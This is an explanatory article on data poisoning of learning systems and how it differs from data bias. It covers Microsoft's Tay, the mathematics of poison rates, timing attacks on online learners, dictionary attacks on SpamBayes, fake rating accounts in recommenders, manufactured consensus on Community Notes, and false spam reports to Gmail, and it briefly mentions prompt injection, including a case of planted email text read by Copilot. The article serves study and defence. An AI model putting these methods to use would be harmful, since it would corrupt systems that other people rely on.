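# Deliberate manipulation of learning systems through their inputs, and how it differs from bias in training data

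## What it means for a system to learn from its users

Some AI systems keep learning after release, from posts, ratings, reports, web pages and conversations. People who supply this material can choose it to change what the system learns, which is called data poisoning. The same systems can also go wrong without an attacker, because their data misrepresents the world or records unfair decisions, which is called data bias. Microsoft's chatbot Tay is the usual first example of poisoning, though the case is less clear-cut than most retellings suggest.

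Microsoft released the chatbot Tay on 23 March 2016, on Twitter and the messaging services Kik and GroupMe. It was an experiment in "conversational understanding" aimed at Americans aged 18 to 24, and it wrote in the slang of a teenage girl. According to IEEE Spectrum's *In 2016, Microsoft’s Racist Chatbot Revealed the Dangers of Online Conversation* (2019), engineers first trained Tay on anonymised public data and material by professional comedians, and intended it to learn more language from the people it talked with. Microsoft advertised this with the line "The more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets", which the Los Angeles Times quoted the same week in *Microsoft kills ‘inappropriate’ AI chatbot that learned too much online*.

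A few hours after the launch, someone posted a link to Tay on the message board 4chan and urged others to flood the bot with racist, misogynistic and antisemitic language. Tay was soon posting praise of Hitler and abuse of feminists. Microsoft took it offline after about 16 hours and more than 95,000 tweets. That Friday Peter Lee, a vice president of Microsoft's research arm, apologised in *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016). Lee blamed "a coordinated attack by a subset of people" who had exploited a vulnerability, and admitted that Microsoft had made "a critical oversight for this specific attack" despite its filters, user studies and stress tests. Lee did not say what the oversight was, as The Washington Post's *Trolls turned Tay, Microsoft's fun millennial AI bot, into a genocidal maniac* (2016) pointed out. The apology also did not explain how Tay turned conversations into later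 replies, and Microsoft published little else about the mechanism.

### What Tay repeated and what it may have learned

Much of the worst material Tay posted was repetition, which a system can do without learning anything. If a user wrote "repeat after me", Tay would post whatever came next. BuzzFeed News' *How The Internet Turned Microsoft's AI Chatbot Into A Neo-Nazi* describes one user who tried to goad Tay into an antisemitic remark, got a reply declining to comment on such issues, and then got the remark by asking Tay to repeat it. The Verge's *Twitter taught Microsoft’s AI chatbot to be a racist asshole* (2016) searched Tay's tweets and found that many of the nastiest were copies of this kind.

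Other posts had no such prompt. When someone asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, Tay answered that he had "learned totalitarianism from adolf hitler, the inventor of atheism". Within 15 hours it had called feminism a "cult" and a "cancer" and also posted "i love feminism now". IEEE Spectrum took the Gervais reply as a sign that Tay had absorbed the trolls' language. It may have, but the reply is weak evidence, because a program that stitches sentences together from a large body of public text might have produced it before any troll arrived.

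Russell Thomas, then a doctoral student at George Mason University, made roughly this case on the blog Exploring Possibility Space (2016). According to Thomas's timeline, the first 4chan thread opened at 11:00, and for nearly six hours its readers trolled Tay more or less at random, in Thomas's view with no lasting effect. At about 16:50 a user stumbled on "repeat after me", and five minutes later instructions were on 4chan. Thomas at first wrote that the echoed text had then entered Tay's language system for reuse, but withdrew the claim the same day after looking for later uses and finding none. Thomas, who acknowledged having no access to Tay's code, guessed that a developer had written the function as a fixed rule and nobody had removed it. Thomas later suggested that it came from ALICE, an older open-source chatbot library, according to flyingpenguin's *Repeat After Me*.

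The experts the Los Angeles Times consulted, who were judging Tay from outside Microsoft, also disagreed. Kris Hammond, a computer scientist at Northwestern University, denied that Tay had learned racism and thought it had reflected what people told it. Caroline Sinders, who worked on chatbots for another company, called it "a really good example of machine learning".

Textbooks such as eCampusOntario's *Why Are We Concerned About Poisoning Attacks?* present Tay as a case of data poisoning. The manipulation was deliberate, but it remains unproven whether it changed what Tay had learned or only what Tay posted on command. Thomas quotes a clearer case from an online forum. A developer's chatbot turned "casually racist" a day or two after going live, and the logs linked the change to one particularly vitriolic user. Months of other conversation weakened the effect but didn't quite remove it.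 This is only an anecdote, but it includes a record connecting one person's input to the bot's later output, which Tay's case lacks.

### Models, parameters, examples and labels

Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, adopt a definition of a model as "a computational construct that makes inferences from inputs to produce outputs". Suppose a firm wants software to rank job applications. The model's input is an application boiled down to a few numbers: years of experience (x₁), a 1 or 0 for a certain certificate (x₂), a 1 or 0 for a gap in employment (x₃). Its output is a score. In the simplest version the model multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results:

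score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃

The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ are the model's parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine its output for a given input. A large language model, the kind of program behind today's chatbots, has billions of parameters and a much more complicated formula.

The certificate's two points come from the firm's past applications, not from a decision by anyone at the firm. Each application is a training example with a label, the answer on record, here "hired" or "rejected". A training program runs an example through the model, compares the score with the label, and shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have made the error smaller. It repeats this for thousands of rounds. The final weight on the certificate depends on the examples, so whoever supplies them can influence it, by an amount that can be calculated. The training program treats the recorded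 label as correct, even if a manager rejected a good candidate out of prejudice.

Language models go through the same process in two stages. In pretraining, developers train the model on a very large body of text. The label for each passage is the word that comes next, so no one has to write labels by hand. In post-training, developers adjust the model with examples of good answers and with people's ratings of its answers.

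### Four ways in which inputs change later behaviour

A system has learned from someone if something in it is different afterwards. Pacchiardi and colleagues model the system's output to an input x as a draw from a probability distribution p(· | z, x), where z is the system's internal state: its parameters, stored notes and the conversation so far. In a frozen system z never changes, so the same question gets the same distribution of answers no matter who used the system before. A self-learning system is one whose behaviour changes with data that arrives after its release. People's inputs can get into z by four routes.

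One is continuous updating, where the parameters change while people use the system. The code editor Cursor comes close to this. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the company collects billions of tokens (fragments of words) from users' sessions with its coding model, converts the users' responses into rewards, adjusts the parameters, tests the result and releases it, all in about five hours. For its autocompletion model, which handles over 400 million requests a day, Cursor learns from which suggestions people accept and which they reject. The updates come in small batches with a test in between, but a user's reaction in the morning can shape the model that others use in the evening.

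The procedure has also gone wrong without an attacker. The coding model Composer has to issue commands to read files or run programs, and Cursor's engineers at first discarded every training example in which the command was invalid. Training therefore penalized Composer for failing a hard task with valid commands but not for issuing an invalid one, so invalid commands became more common on tasks where it was likely to fail. The engineers fixed this by keeping those examples and counting them as failures.

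Periodic retraining on logs is slower and more common. The developer freezes the model, releases it, stores what users do with it, and later trains a new version on a selection of the logs. *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, January 2026) describes the leading companies' large language models as changing only between releases and learning nothing while users are talking to them. Cursor puts the usual interval at a few months. A manipulated input therefore does not change the model when it arrives. If no filter removes it from the log, it takes effect in a version released long after it was written, which gives the developer time to look for it.

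Preference tuning uses people's judgments of a model's answers, whereas retraining on logs uses what people wrote. A rater compares answers, and post-training then makes answers like the preferred ones more likely and answers like the rejected ones less likely, even for questions the rater never asked. According to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, developers do this in large batches before release, and praising a model during a chat does not change its parameters. A user's thumbs-up affects the model only if the developer saves it and uses it in a later round of tuning. *Teaching AI to learn* presents this as fortunate, because malicious users could easily make a model racist if it updated on every piece of feedback.

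The remaining route, persistent memory, leaves the parameters unchanged. An assistant stores notes from one conversation and reads them in later ones, so z changes because the store has changed. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative does not count this as learning, reasoning that the model is only looking something up. Pacchiardi and colleagues do count it, and their convention is more useful here, since someone who gets bad advice in May because of a note from April has little reason to care where the note was stored. Memory is much easier to repair, though, because a developer or user can delete a note, while no one has a reliable way to remove a single bad pattern from a model's parameters. A bad note also usually affects fewer people, since notes tend to belong to one person's assistant and parameters serve everybody, although Pacchiardi and colleagues observe that developers can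 build either kind of learning for one user or for all.

### Inputs that fool a system once

Many attacks on AI systems involve no learning. An adversarial example is an input altered so that the model gets it wrong. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020), a catalogue of attacks on AI systems that the American research organisation still updates, includes a test in which a team playing the attacker used an automated process to keep altering an image until the model misread it, though a person could not notice the changes. The attack did not change the model, which would have handled the next ordinary image as usual. In the formula above, the attacker changed x but not z. The US standards agency, NIST (2023), accordingly lists this kind of attack, which it calls evasion, separately from data poisoning.

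Most prompt injection also leaves the system unchanged. The attacker writes text that a language model treats as an instruction, though the attacker has no authority to give one. MITRE records a case in which someone used prompt injection to extract the secret key that a mathematics application needed to access its language model. The attack caused harm even though the model did not learn from it.

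The exceptions arise when the text ends up somewhere the system will read again. In another of MITRE's cases, security researchers emailed a user of Microsoft's office assistant Copilot. Copilot indexed the message without anyone opening it, then read the planted text whenever a search retrieved it. A single long conversation is a borderline case. Pacchiardi and colleagues point out that a model's safeguards can weaken over many turns, so its state does change, but it resets when the session ends. It seems sensible to call that fooling the system and to reserve "changing" for effects that outlast the conversation. If Thomas is right about Tay, "repeat after me" also fooled it.

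### Poisoning and bias

A system that learns from its users can develop the same bad behaviour with or without an attacker. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative imagines a coding assistant that adjusts its behaviour according to what satisfies users. Most people who argue with its refusals turn out to have legitimate reasons, so it refuses less and less over thousands of conversations, even though no one has attacked it. Pacchiardi and colleagues imagine an attacker deliberately weakening a model's refusals over time with a series of chemistry questions that each look harmless.

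Data poisoning means deliberately adding or altering data that a system learns from, in order to change its later behaviour. Each item an attacker adds to the data is a planted example, and the poison rate, written ε, is the share of the learning data made up of planted examples.

Data bias is a systematic gap between the data and what it should represent that arises without any intent to manipulate the system. It can exist in data that no attacker has touched.

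In the hiring example, suppose the firm's managers spent years rejecting qualified people who had taken time out to raise children. The applications are all genuine, and the labels accurately record the managers' decisions. Training on them gives the employment gap a negative weight, and the model goes on marking such people down after the managers have retired. This is data bias rather than manipulation, because the managers treated the applicants unfairly but were not trying to influence a model, which may not even have existed at the time.

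Now suppose that the managers were fair, that the firm retrains its model every few months, and that a rival wants to hire people who hold a particular certificate. The rival sends in many fake applications that list the certificate but are hopeless in every other respect, and recruiters reject them. After the next retraining, the model treats the certificate as a sign of a bad candidate and ranks real holders lower, and the rival hires them. Although the rival's applicants do not exist, every label is a fair judgement of its application, and the firm's recruiters could review all their decisions without finding one to correct.

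## How planted examples change what a model learns

The rival in the hiring example wanted the model to rank holders of one certificate lower, knew that the firm retrained every few months, and could send in applications but not decide how recruiters labelled them. These facts make up a threat model, a statement of what an attacker wants, knows and can change. Any claim that an attack works, or that a defence stops it, depends on the threat model it assumes. For example, a check that catches fake applications would not stop a recruiter paid by the rival from changing the labels on real ones.

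### What attackers want, know and can change

*Adversarial Machine Learning*, the NIST taxonomy of attacks by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), divides data poisoning into three kinds according to the attacker's goal. Availability poisoning aims to make the model worse on nearly everything, until people stop using it. Targeted poisoning aims to cause a particular error on a few chosen inputs or on one group of inputs, as in the example of the hiring rival. Backdoor poisoning aims to teach the model a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger the attacker chose. The taxonomy traces backdoors to BadNets, a 2017 attack that added a small patch to some training images and changed their labels to a class the attackers had picked. The trained classifier then put any image with the patch into that class. Later researchers did the same to face recognition, using sunglasses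 and earrings as triggers.

General degradation is the easiest to notice because it lowers the accuracy figures that developers already watch. A targeted error or a backdoor can leave those figures almost unchanged. A backdoor takes more effort, though, because someone also has to get the trigger into a later input.

Attackers also differ in what they know. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the training data, the model's design and its settings. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing and can at most send the system queries. Gray-box attacks fall in between. Much of the research assumes a white-box attacker, because a defence that works in the worst case should also work in milder ones. The damage reported in these studies is therefore closer to an upper limit than to a forecast.

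The attacker's access often matters most. Some attackers can set the labels on their planted examples, but many can't. Vassilev and colleagues give the example of malware detection, where anyone can submit a file to a shared platform and antivirus tools then label it. This is a clean-label attack, because the attacker chooses the file but not its label. The hiring rival's attack was also of this kind.

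### The shift in the parameters

At a poison rate of ε, the learning data comes from a mixture:

P_ε = (1 − ε)P + εQ

P is the distribution of the clean data, meaning how often each possible example appears in it, and Q is the distribution of the planted examples.

Training searches for the parameters, written θ, that give the lowest loss, a number measuring how badly the model's outputs fit the examples on average. Call the result of training on clean data alone θ₀, and the result of training on the mixture θ_ε. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, prove that for small ε the difference is approximately

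θ_ε − θ₀ ≈ −εH⁻¹g

Here g is the slope, or gradient, of the planted examples' loss at θ₀, which is how fast that loss rises as each parameter increases. Strictly, one subtracts the clean loss's slope from g, but that slope is zero because θ₀ is the clean loss's lowest point. The minus sign is there because training moves downhill. H describes the curvature of the clean loss, or how steeply it climbs as the parameters leave their best values, and multiplying by its inverse H⁻¹ amounts to dividing by that steepness. The formula follows because, at the new lowest point, the slope of the clean loss (H times the shift) cancels the planted examples' contribution (ε times g).

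An average is about the simplest thing a system can learn, and the formula is exact for it. If an attacker adds 10 values of 1,000 to 990 clean values of 10, the average rises from 10 to 19.9, although only 1% of the data is false. In the formula, ε is 0.01, H is 1 (if the loss is half the squared distance from each value) and g is 10 − 1,000 = −990, which gives a shift of 9.9. If the system caps every value at 20 before averaging, the average is 10.1.

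The effect of planted examples therefore depends on more than their number. Extreme examples make g larger, which is why the cap helps so much. Small curvature also makes the shift larger, and curvature is small wherever the clean data has little bearing on a parameter. If only 20 of the 990 clean applications list a certain certificate, then ten planted ones that list it are a third of the evidence on that certificate, even though they are 1% of the file. So an attacker can change how a model treats something rare more easily than how it treats something common.

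### How overall quality falls

The harm from a shift in the parameters has to be measured separately, and for the average, a natural measure is the squared distance from the right answer. Ten planted values, a poison rate of 1%, shift the average by 9.9, which gives a squared distance of about 98. Five planted values shift it by 4.95, which gives a squared distance of about 24.5, so halving the number of planted values reduces the harm to a quarter.

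Halder and colleagues prove that this holds much more widely. If the loss is smooth and θ₀ is both a proper minimum and the best point on the data used for evaluation, harm to overall quality generally grows as ε². This is because the loss surface is level at its lowest point, like the bottom of a bowl, so a small step away raises the loss very little, and the increase grows with the square of the step.

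Cutting the poison rate to a tenth cuts the loss in overall quality to a hundredth, which is reassuring for a developer worried about general degradation. It is much less reassuring about targeted errors, because the model's parameters, and in general its output on any one input, move in proportion to the poison rate. Leaving constants aside, a poison rate of one in a thousand can move a chosen output by about a thousandth while overall quality changes by about a millionth. Someone watching only overall quality would probably miss the change in that output.

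Language models don't seem to follow the ε² rule. Halder and colleagues trained models of about 135 million to 1.3 billion parameters on web text, and compared each poisoned model with a clean one of the same design trained on the same amount of text. The planted examples were short chats in which the user's message contained a fixed string of unusual characters and the reply was either gibberish or a passage in French. They measured harm by the increase in perplexity, a score for how badly a model predicts the next word, on clean text. The increase roughly followed Cεᵃ, where C is a constant, but the exponent a was not a whole number. It started near 1, then fell as training went on in the smaller models and rose in the larger ones. With an exponent of 1, a tenth of the poison does a tenth of the harm, so light contamination matters more than it would under the ε² rule.

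Under the smooth conditions only whole-number powers are possible, so a fractional exponent means that one of the conditions fails. Halder and colleagues suspect heavy tails, where rare, extreme examples contain much of what there is to learn. In the example of the average, the cap at 20 did no harm because no genuine value was above 20. If some had been, a low cap would have discarded real information and a high one would have let in more poison. The best cap then depends on ε, and the harm at that cap can follow a fractional power of ε. Halder and colleagues argue that stopping training after a finite time works like such a cap, because it leaves the rarest patterns half-learned.

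They also solved a simplified model of this kind exactly and found that the result depends on the amount of clean data per parameter. When each parameter has only a few clean examples, a single planted one dominates any parameter it affects, but when clean data is plentiful, the poison spreads thinly across all the parameters. In one version, where a genuine value exceeds t with probability 1/t², harm grows as the square root of ε in the data-poor case and in proportion to ε in the data-rich case. Removing 99% of the poison would then remove 90% of the harm in the data-poor case and 99% in the data-rich case, compared with 99.99% under the ε² rule.

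The measured power law is better established than this explanation of it. Halder and colleagues acknowledge that extending their simplified model to real language models relies on unconfirmed assumptions, and that the law may not hold for very small ε. They used higher poison rates than those in research on backdoors, and they did not measure whether the odd string of characters worked as a trigger. Backdoors may also follow a different rule. Halder and colleagues cite evidence that a successful backdoor needs a nearly constant number of planted examples, not a fixed share of the data.

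### Learning from one input at a time

All of this treats the training data as a single heap, in which order makes no difference. A system that updates continuously takes its inputs one by one, and a simple rule for doing so is

θ ← θ + η(x − θ)

where θ is the current estimate, x is the new input and η, the learning rate, is the fraction of the gap between them that the system closes at each step. Imagine a service that estimates how likely a certain kind of post is to be abusive, with honest users sending 0 and an attacker sending 1. At η = 0.05, the first planted input moves the estimate from 0 to 0.05. The second moves it to 0.0975, because it closes 5% of a slightly smaller gap. After n planted inputs in a row the estimate is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which for 14 inputs is 0.51. If the service hides posts once the estimate passes one half, 14 inputs are enough.

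Later honest inputs undo this effect at the same speed. Fourteen zeros bring the estimate down to 0.25, and 45 bring it to about 0.05. The estimate recovers even if nobody finds or deletes the planted inputs, as long as the attacker stops and honest inputs keep coming.

How much an attack achieves therefore depends on when the planted inputs arrive. Suppose 14 of 100 inputs are planted. The plain average of all 100 is 0.14 in any order. Under the update rule, the final estimate is 0.51 if the planted inputs come last and less than 0.01 if they come first. If they are evenly spaced, the estimate ends up moving between about 0.12 and 0.17. An attacker who needs the system to be wrong on one particular day does best to send all the planted inputs in the hours before, while one who needs it to be wrong all the time has to keep sending them.

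A lower learning rate reduces the effect of a burst. At η = 0.01, the same 14 inputs move the estimate only to 0.13. But the system then takes five times as long to follow a genuine change, which is too slow for some systems. Vassilev and colleagues mention detectors for cyberattacks on industrial plants. Operators often retrain these detectors on data from the running plant because its readings drift. Researchers have proposed an attack in which the attacker imitates the signals of corrupted sensors during retraining, so that the detector later classifies a real attack as normal operation.

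### Planning an attack on a stream of data

Wang and Chaudhuri (2018), in *Data Poisoning Attacks against Online Learning*, framed the question of timing as an optimisation problem. Their learner is a classifier that adds up weighted inputs, much like the hiring model, and adjusts its weights w after each example in a stream of length T. The attacker may alter at most K examples and must keep each one within a permitted range of values, which limits the effect of any single example. The attacker tries to maximise the classifier's final error, f(w_T), if people will use only the finished version, or the total error, f(w₁) + … + f(w_T), if they use it throughout training.

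Altering one example changes the weights, and so changes every later update in the stream. Wang and Chaudhuri calculate this effect for each example by working back through the updates. Checking every possible choice of K examples to alter would take far too long, so they tried shortcuts. One repeatedly alters whichever example currently has the most influence. Another looks for the best unbroken run of K examples. A third, which they call teach-and-reinforce, alters a batch at the start and then further examples at regular intervals.

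Wang and Chaudhuri tested these attacks on streams of 400 examples from four datasets, including handwritten digits and spam. When attacks were judged only by their effect on the final classifier, the best positions depended on the learning rate. If the rate was constant or shrank slowly, the methods that could alter any part of the stream altered the end, consistent with the arithmetic above. If it shrank quickly, they altered the start, because later steps were too small to undo an early error. When attacks were judged by their effect on the classifier throughout the stream, the changes were mostly nearer the start or spread out. Overall, the best of these attacks did more damage than either an attack that ignored order or simple label flipping. The damage was greatest for learners whose rates shrank quickly, and Wang and Chaudhuri conjecture that such classifiers depend too heavily on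 a few early examples.

Their attacker knows the whole stream in advance, including examples that have not arrived yet, which is a lot to assume. Zhang, Zhu and Lessard (2019), in *Online Data Poisoning Attacks*, dropped that assumption. In their version the attacker sees the current model and the next genuine example, and passes on an altered copy. Each step has a cost for the attacker:

cost = λ × (distance of the model from what the attacker wants) + (size of the alteration)

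The weight λ sets how much the attacker cares about the result compared with the effort. The attacker tries to keep the weighted total low over time, with later steps counting slightly less. This is a control problem, like steering an aircraft on little fuel through winds that can't be predicted exactly. The attacker uses past examples to guess future ones, plans a series of alterations, carries out only the first, and plans again when the next example arrives.

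In the simplest test, the learner estimated the centres of two clusters of numbers, which were at −1 and +1. Its estimates started at −2 and +2, and the attacker wanted to move them out to −3 and +3. Over 500 steps, an attacker that left the data alone received a total penalty of 3,643. A greedy attacker, which minimised the penalty at each step separately, did little better at 3,372. An attacker that planned ahead reduced the penalty to 1,265, close to the 1,256 achieved by one that knew the entire future. The planner made large, heavily penalised alterations early on to move the estimates to their targets, then small ones to keep them there. The greedy attacker never made the large alterations because it considered only the current step. On ten real learning tasks, greedy attacks again barely improved on doing nothing.

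So an attacker loses very little by not knowing which data will come next, and keeping that data secret gives a developer little protection. Zhang and colleagues also prove a limit on the attacker's loss, and the limit shrinks as the attacker sees more of the data.

Margiotta, Goldt and Sanguinetti (2023), in *Attacks on Online Learners*, found instead that a well-tuned greedy attack can come close to the best possible one. Two differences help reconcile this with the earlier result. The greedy attacker in their study weights the harm at the next step by an amount chosen beforehand through simulations of the long run, so it has some foresight. It also alters labels, not inputs.

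They also find that a simple learner that updates on very large batches settles at a fraction 1/(C + 1) of the way from the truth to the attacker's target, where C is the cost of altering labels. As C falls, the model moves smoothly towards the target. If the target is the exact opposite of the truth, accuracy stays at 100% until the model passes the halfway point, at C = 1, and then drops to zero. A developer who monitored only accuracy would therefore miss the change in the parameters until accuracy collapsed.

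Planted examples move a model closer to the attacker's target when it learns from smaller batches. At C = 1, a greedy attack moves the model an average of 75% of the way to the target when the learner updates after every example, 55% with batches of ten, and 50% with very large batches. Experiments on image classifiers, including larger neural networks, showed the same general pattern.

These studies explain a good deal about timing, but their attackers have unusual powers. All of them can rewrite examples on the way to the learner, and the greedy and planning attackers can also watch its parameters change. An ordinary user of a service can only add their own inputs.

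### Poisoning a spam filter by sending it spam

In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues (2008) studied SpamBayes, a free filter with more than 700,000 downloads. They imagined an organisation that retrains the filter regularly, perhaps weekly, on all the mail its staff receive. An attacker can then add training examples by sending emails, which requires no special access. The attacker writes the body of these emails but does not control the headers, and the filter always learns from them as spam, which is the correct label.

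The aim is not to slip these emails past the filter. It is to make the filter block so much legitimate mail that people switch it off, after which they see all the spam. SpamBayes gives every word a score between 0 and 1:

score = s / (s + h)

where s is the share of spam messages that contain the word and h is the share of legitimate messages that contain it. Take a word that appears in 200 of 5,000 legitimate messages and 5 of 5,000 spam messages. Then h is 4%, s is 0.1%, and the score is 0.02, a strong sign of legitimate mail. Now the attacker sends 100 spam messages containing the word. It appears in 105 of 5,100 spam messages, s rises to about 2.1%, and the score jumps to 0.34.

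The scores of rarer words shift more. If a client's name appears in only 10 legitimate messages and no spam, its spam score would rise from 0 to 0.91, turning it from evidence that a message is legitimate into evidence that it is spam. This is the same effect of small curvature, in a system simple enough to check by hand.

SpamBayes adjusts these scores slightly for words it has seldom seen, then combines the most informative ones into a score for the whole message. By default, it treats a message as legitimate up to 0.15, as spam above 0.9, and as "unsure" in between. Nelson and colleagues point out that this design helps the attacker because putting one word in an attack email does not affect any other word's score, and raising a word's score never lowers a message's score. Adding more words therefore never weakens the attack, so the ideal attack email contains every word the victim might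 receive, and a dictionary is a fair substitute for that list.

They used a public collection of 92,189 emails, built around the real mail of the energy company Enron. They trained the filter on 10,000 messages, half of them spam, added attack emails making up 0.1% to 10% of the training set, and tested the result on messages the filter had not seen. One version of the attack used an English dictionary of 98,568 words. Another used the 90,000 most common words from Usenet, an old network of discussion groups, and did more damage because it included the slang and misspellings found in real emails. A third, idealised version assumed the attacker could include every possible word.

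With 101 attack emails, about 1% of the training set, every version of the dictionary attack made the filter so inaccurate that Nelson and colleagues judged most users would gain nothing by keeping it on. The attacker needs to know roughly how the filter works and what language the victim reads, but nothing about the victim's mail.

The 1% figure is a share of messages, so it understates how much text the attacker planted. An email containing a whole dictionary is very long, as Nelson and colleagues acknowledge. At 204 attack emails, or 2% of the messages, the planted text had 6.4 to 7 times as many words as all the original mail together, which made the poison rate about 86% when counted in words. A poison rate means little unless one knows what the researchers counted. Halder and colleagues, for example, counted fragments of words.

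Nelson and colleagues also tried a targeted version, which needs far less text. A contractor could use it to stop a customer from receiving a competitor's bid, by sending the customer spam that contains words the bid will probably use, such as the names of the competitor's company, products and staff. To simulate this, the researchers targeted 20 legitimate emails, one at a time, and gave the attacker some probability of guessing each word in them. With 300 attack emails against an inbox of 5,000 messages, guessing 30% of the words changed the filter's decision on 60% of the targets. With 100 attack emails and half the words guessed, the filter misclassified 32% of the targets.

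Partial guesses work this well because wrong ones weaken the attack so little. In the earlier example, 100 attack emails that contained the word raised its score from 0.02 to 0.34. If the attacker had left the word out, the emails would still have increased the total number of spam messages, making the word look slightly more legitimate, but its score would have fallen only from 0.0244 to 0.0239.

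## Manipulation through ratings, clicks and reports

Users of many services can't change a film, a post or a chatbot's answer, but they can rate it, click on it or report it, and the service trains on these responses. The spammer in Nelson and colleagues' study had the opposite kind of control, since he could write the emails but not decide how the filter labelled them. An attacker who can only rate, click or report has to use ordinary accounts, each of which has little effect on its own.

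### Fake ratings in recommender systems

Recommender systems predict which films, products or posts a person will like. Many use collaborative filtering, which predicts a person's rating of an item from the ratings of people with similar tastes.

Suppose 50 people have rated a film, with an average of 4.6 stars out of 5, and someone who wants to lower its rating opens ten accounts that each give it one star. The fake ratings are now a sixth of the total, and the plain average falls to 4.0. Ana has not seen the film, and the system predicts her rating using only the ten of the 50 raters who share her tastes, who also gave it 4.6 on average. If the fake accounts have rated other films the way Ana's group does, the system counts them as part of the group. They then make up half of the ratings used for Ana, and her predicted rating falls from 4.6 to (10 × 4.6 + 10 × 1) / 20 = 2.8.

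The mean prediction shift is the average of such changes over everyone who has not yet rated the item. Archimbaud, Alfons and Wilms (2024), in *Towards Reliable Recommender Systems for Rating Data*, measured it on MovieLens, a public collection of film ratings. They targeted the film with the highest average rating among those with at least 50 ratings, and added fake accounts equal to 10%, 15% or 20% of the number of people who had rated it. Every fake account gave the target one star. Some gave each of the other films its most common rating, to look typical. Others gave every other film five stars, and others also gave one star to unpopular films so that the system would associate the target with them.

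The predictions of a widely used statistical method and of a neural network shifted further as the number of fake accounts grew, enough that the system might recommend the film to far fewer people. In separate simulations with a ten-point scale, the statistical method's predictions fell by at least one point on average. Archimbaud and colleagues' own method limits the influence of large errors, much as the cap at 20 did for the average in the earlier example, and the mean shift in its predictions on MovieLens stayed close to zero.

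To promote an obscure item, an attacker has to raise its predicted rating and also get it ahead of thousands of others, into one of the few places that people see. Earlier research suggested that this would take fake accounts equal to more than 1% of a platform's users, or more than 10,000 accounts on a platform with a million. *IndirectAD* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that needs fewer fake accounts. The attacker knows part of the platform's data but not its algorithm, and first looks for a second item that the targeted users would readily accept. The fake accounts then interact with both items, and the recommender learns that people who like one tend to like the other.

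Mao and colleagues tested the attack on Amazon book data with about 22,000 users. They added ten fake accounts, equal to 0.1% of the users in the half of the data used to plan the attack. Before the attack, the target book was in nobody's top 20 recommendations. Afterward, it was in the top 20 for 1.14% of the targeted users, who had similar tastes. When the attack targeted a random third of users instead, the figure was 0.40%. An older method of inserting fake accounts had no effect in either case.

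These effects are small in absolute terms. The hit rates reported for the targeted group are all multiples of one in 1,050, which suggests that the group had about that many members and that 1.14% was 12 people. Even so, the attack reached more than one real person per fake account. Mao and colleagues used public datasets, not a live platform, and their attacker did not have to get past new-account checks or bot detection. The fake accounts also paired two items that people seldom choose together, which made them easier to detect. A simple detector that looked for odd pairings ranked a fake account as more suspicious than a genuine one 72% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

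### Manufactured agreement on Community Notes

A system can demand more than a large number of favourable ratings. On X, formerly Twitter, users write short notes correcting misleading posts, and other users rate each note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. This system, Community Notes, shows a note publicly only if people who usually disagree with one another both find it helpful. It predicts each rating with a formula:

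predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

Here μ is the average rating, i_u is how generously user u tends to rate, and i_n is the general quality of note n. The last term is the product of the user's and the note's positions on a single scale, which usually corresponds to political orientation. The system learns all these numbers from the ratings, and a note needs an i_n above 0.40 to appear. If only one side likes a note, the last term can account for that support and i_n stays low, but it can't account for support from both sides, which raises i_n instead.

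A user's position depends entirely on that user's past ratings, so anyone can acquire one by rating notes. *Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026), a joint study by Stanford University and X, simulated an attacker whose accounts first rate old notes as people of different political views would. Once the system has placed these accounts on opposite sides, they all rate the target note as helpful, and the system treats this as agreement between opponents. The 100 simulated accounts rated 100 old notes each and ended up spread over most of the scale.

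Selvam and colleagues then calculated how many extra ratings it would take to push real notes over the threshold. Fewer than ten were enough for 7.0% of the notes that scored below the median if accounts held the positions the simulated accounts had reached, and for 10.7% if accounts could take any position on the full scale. Notes with scores below −0.05 were all out of reach. They estimated that manipulating one note would cost about $30, based on $3 a month for a phone number to verify each account and a few cents of labour per rating.

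They also found that a rating of "not helpful" can raise a note's score. The system in effect plots each rating against the rater's position and draws a line through the points, and i_n is the line's height at position zero. Suppose the raters so far all sit at −0.5 and liked the note. A hostile rating from someone at −1 pulls down the left end of the line, so the line slopes upwards more steeply and is higher at position zero. A rule that only discounted suspicious praise would therefore miss some attacks.

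The calculation covers only the core formula, and X has other protections. It looks for accounts whose ratings match too closely, checks scores with the most active 0.1% of raters left out, and requires at least four "helpful" ratings from each side of the scale. The attack would meet the last requirement almost automatically, but the other two would make it harder to use the same accounts repeatedly. A bad note that becomes public also attracts new ratings from real users, who may vote it down. After the study, X added a filter that recalculates a note's score using only the ratings X asked for, and keeps the note hidden if the two scores differ too much. Attackers can't choose which notes X will ask about.

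### False reports to Gmail

Records of real attacks of this kind are rarer than simulations. Bursztein (2018), who had worked on defending Google's services, wrote in *Attacks against machine learning* that some of the most advanced spam groups regularly tried to mislead Gmail's filter by reporting huge numbers of spam emails as "not spam". Google saw at least four large attempts between the end of November 2017 and early 2018.

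Nelson and colleagues' attacker wanted the filter to block legitimate mail, whereas these groups wanted it to let spam through. The groups also controlled the label, which made manipulation easier. The SpamBayes formula from the previous section roughly illustrates the effect, although Gmail combines several more complicated systems. A word that appears in 400 of 5,000 spam messages and 10 of 5,000 legitimate ones scores 0.98, a strong sign of spam. If a spam group sends 200 more messages containing the word to accounts it controls and reports each one as "not spam", the word appears in 210 of 5,200 supposedly legitimate messages and its score drops to 0.66.

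Bursztein's description is good evidence that well-organised groups thought false reports worth the effort, but little evidence of how well the reports worked. Bursztein does not say whether any of the four attempts changed what Gmail let through, how many accounts took part, or how Google traced the reports to spammers.

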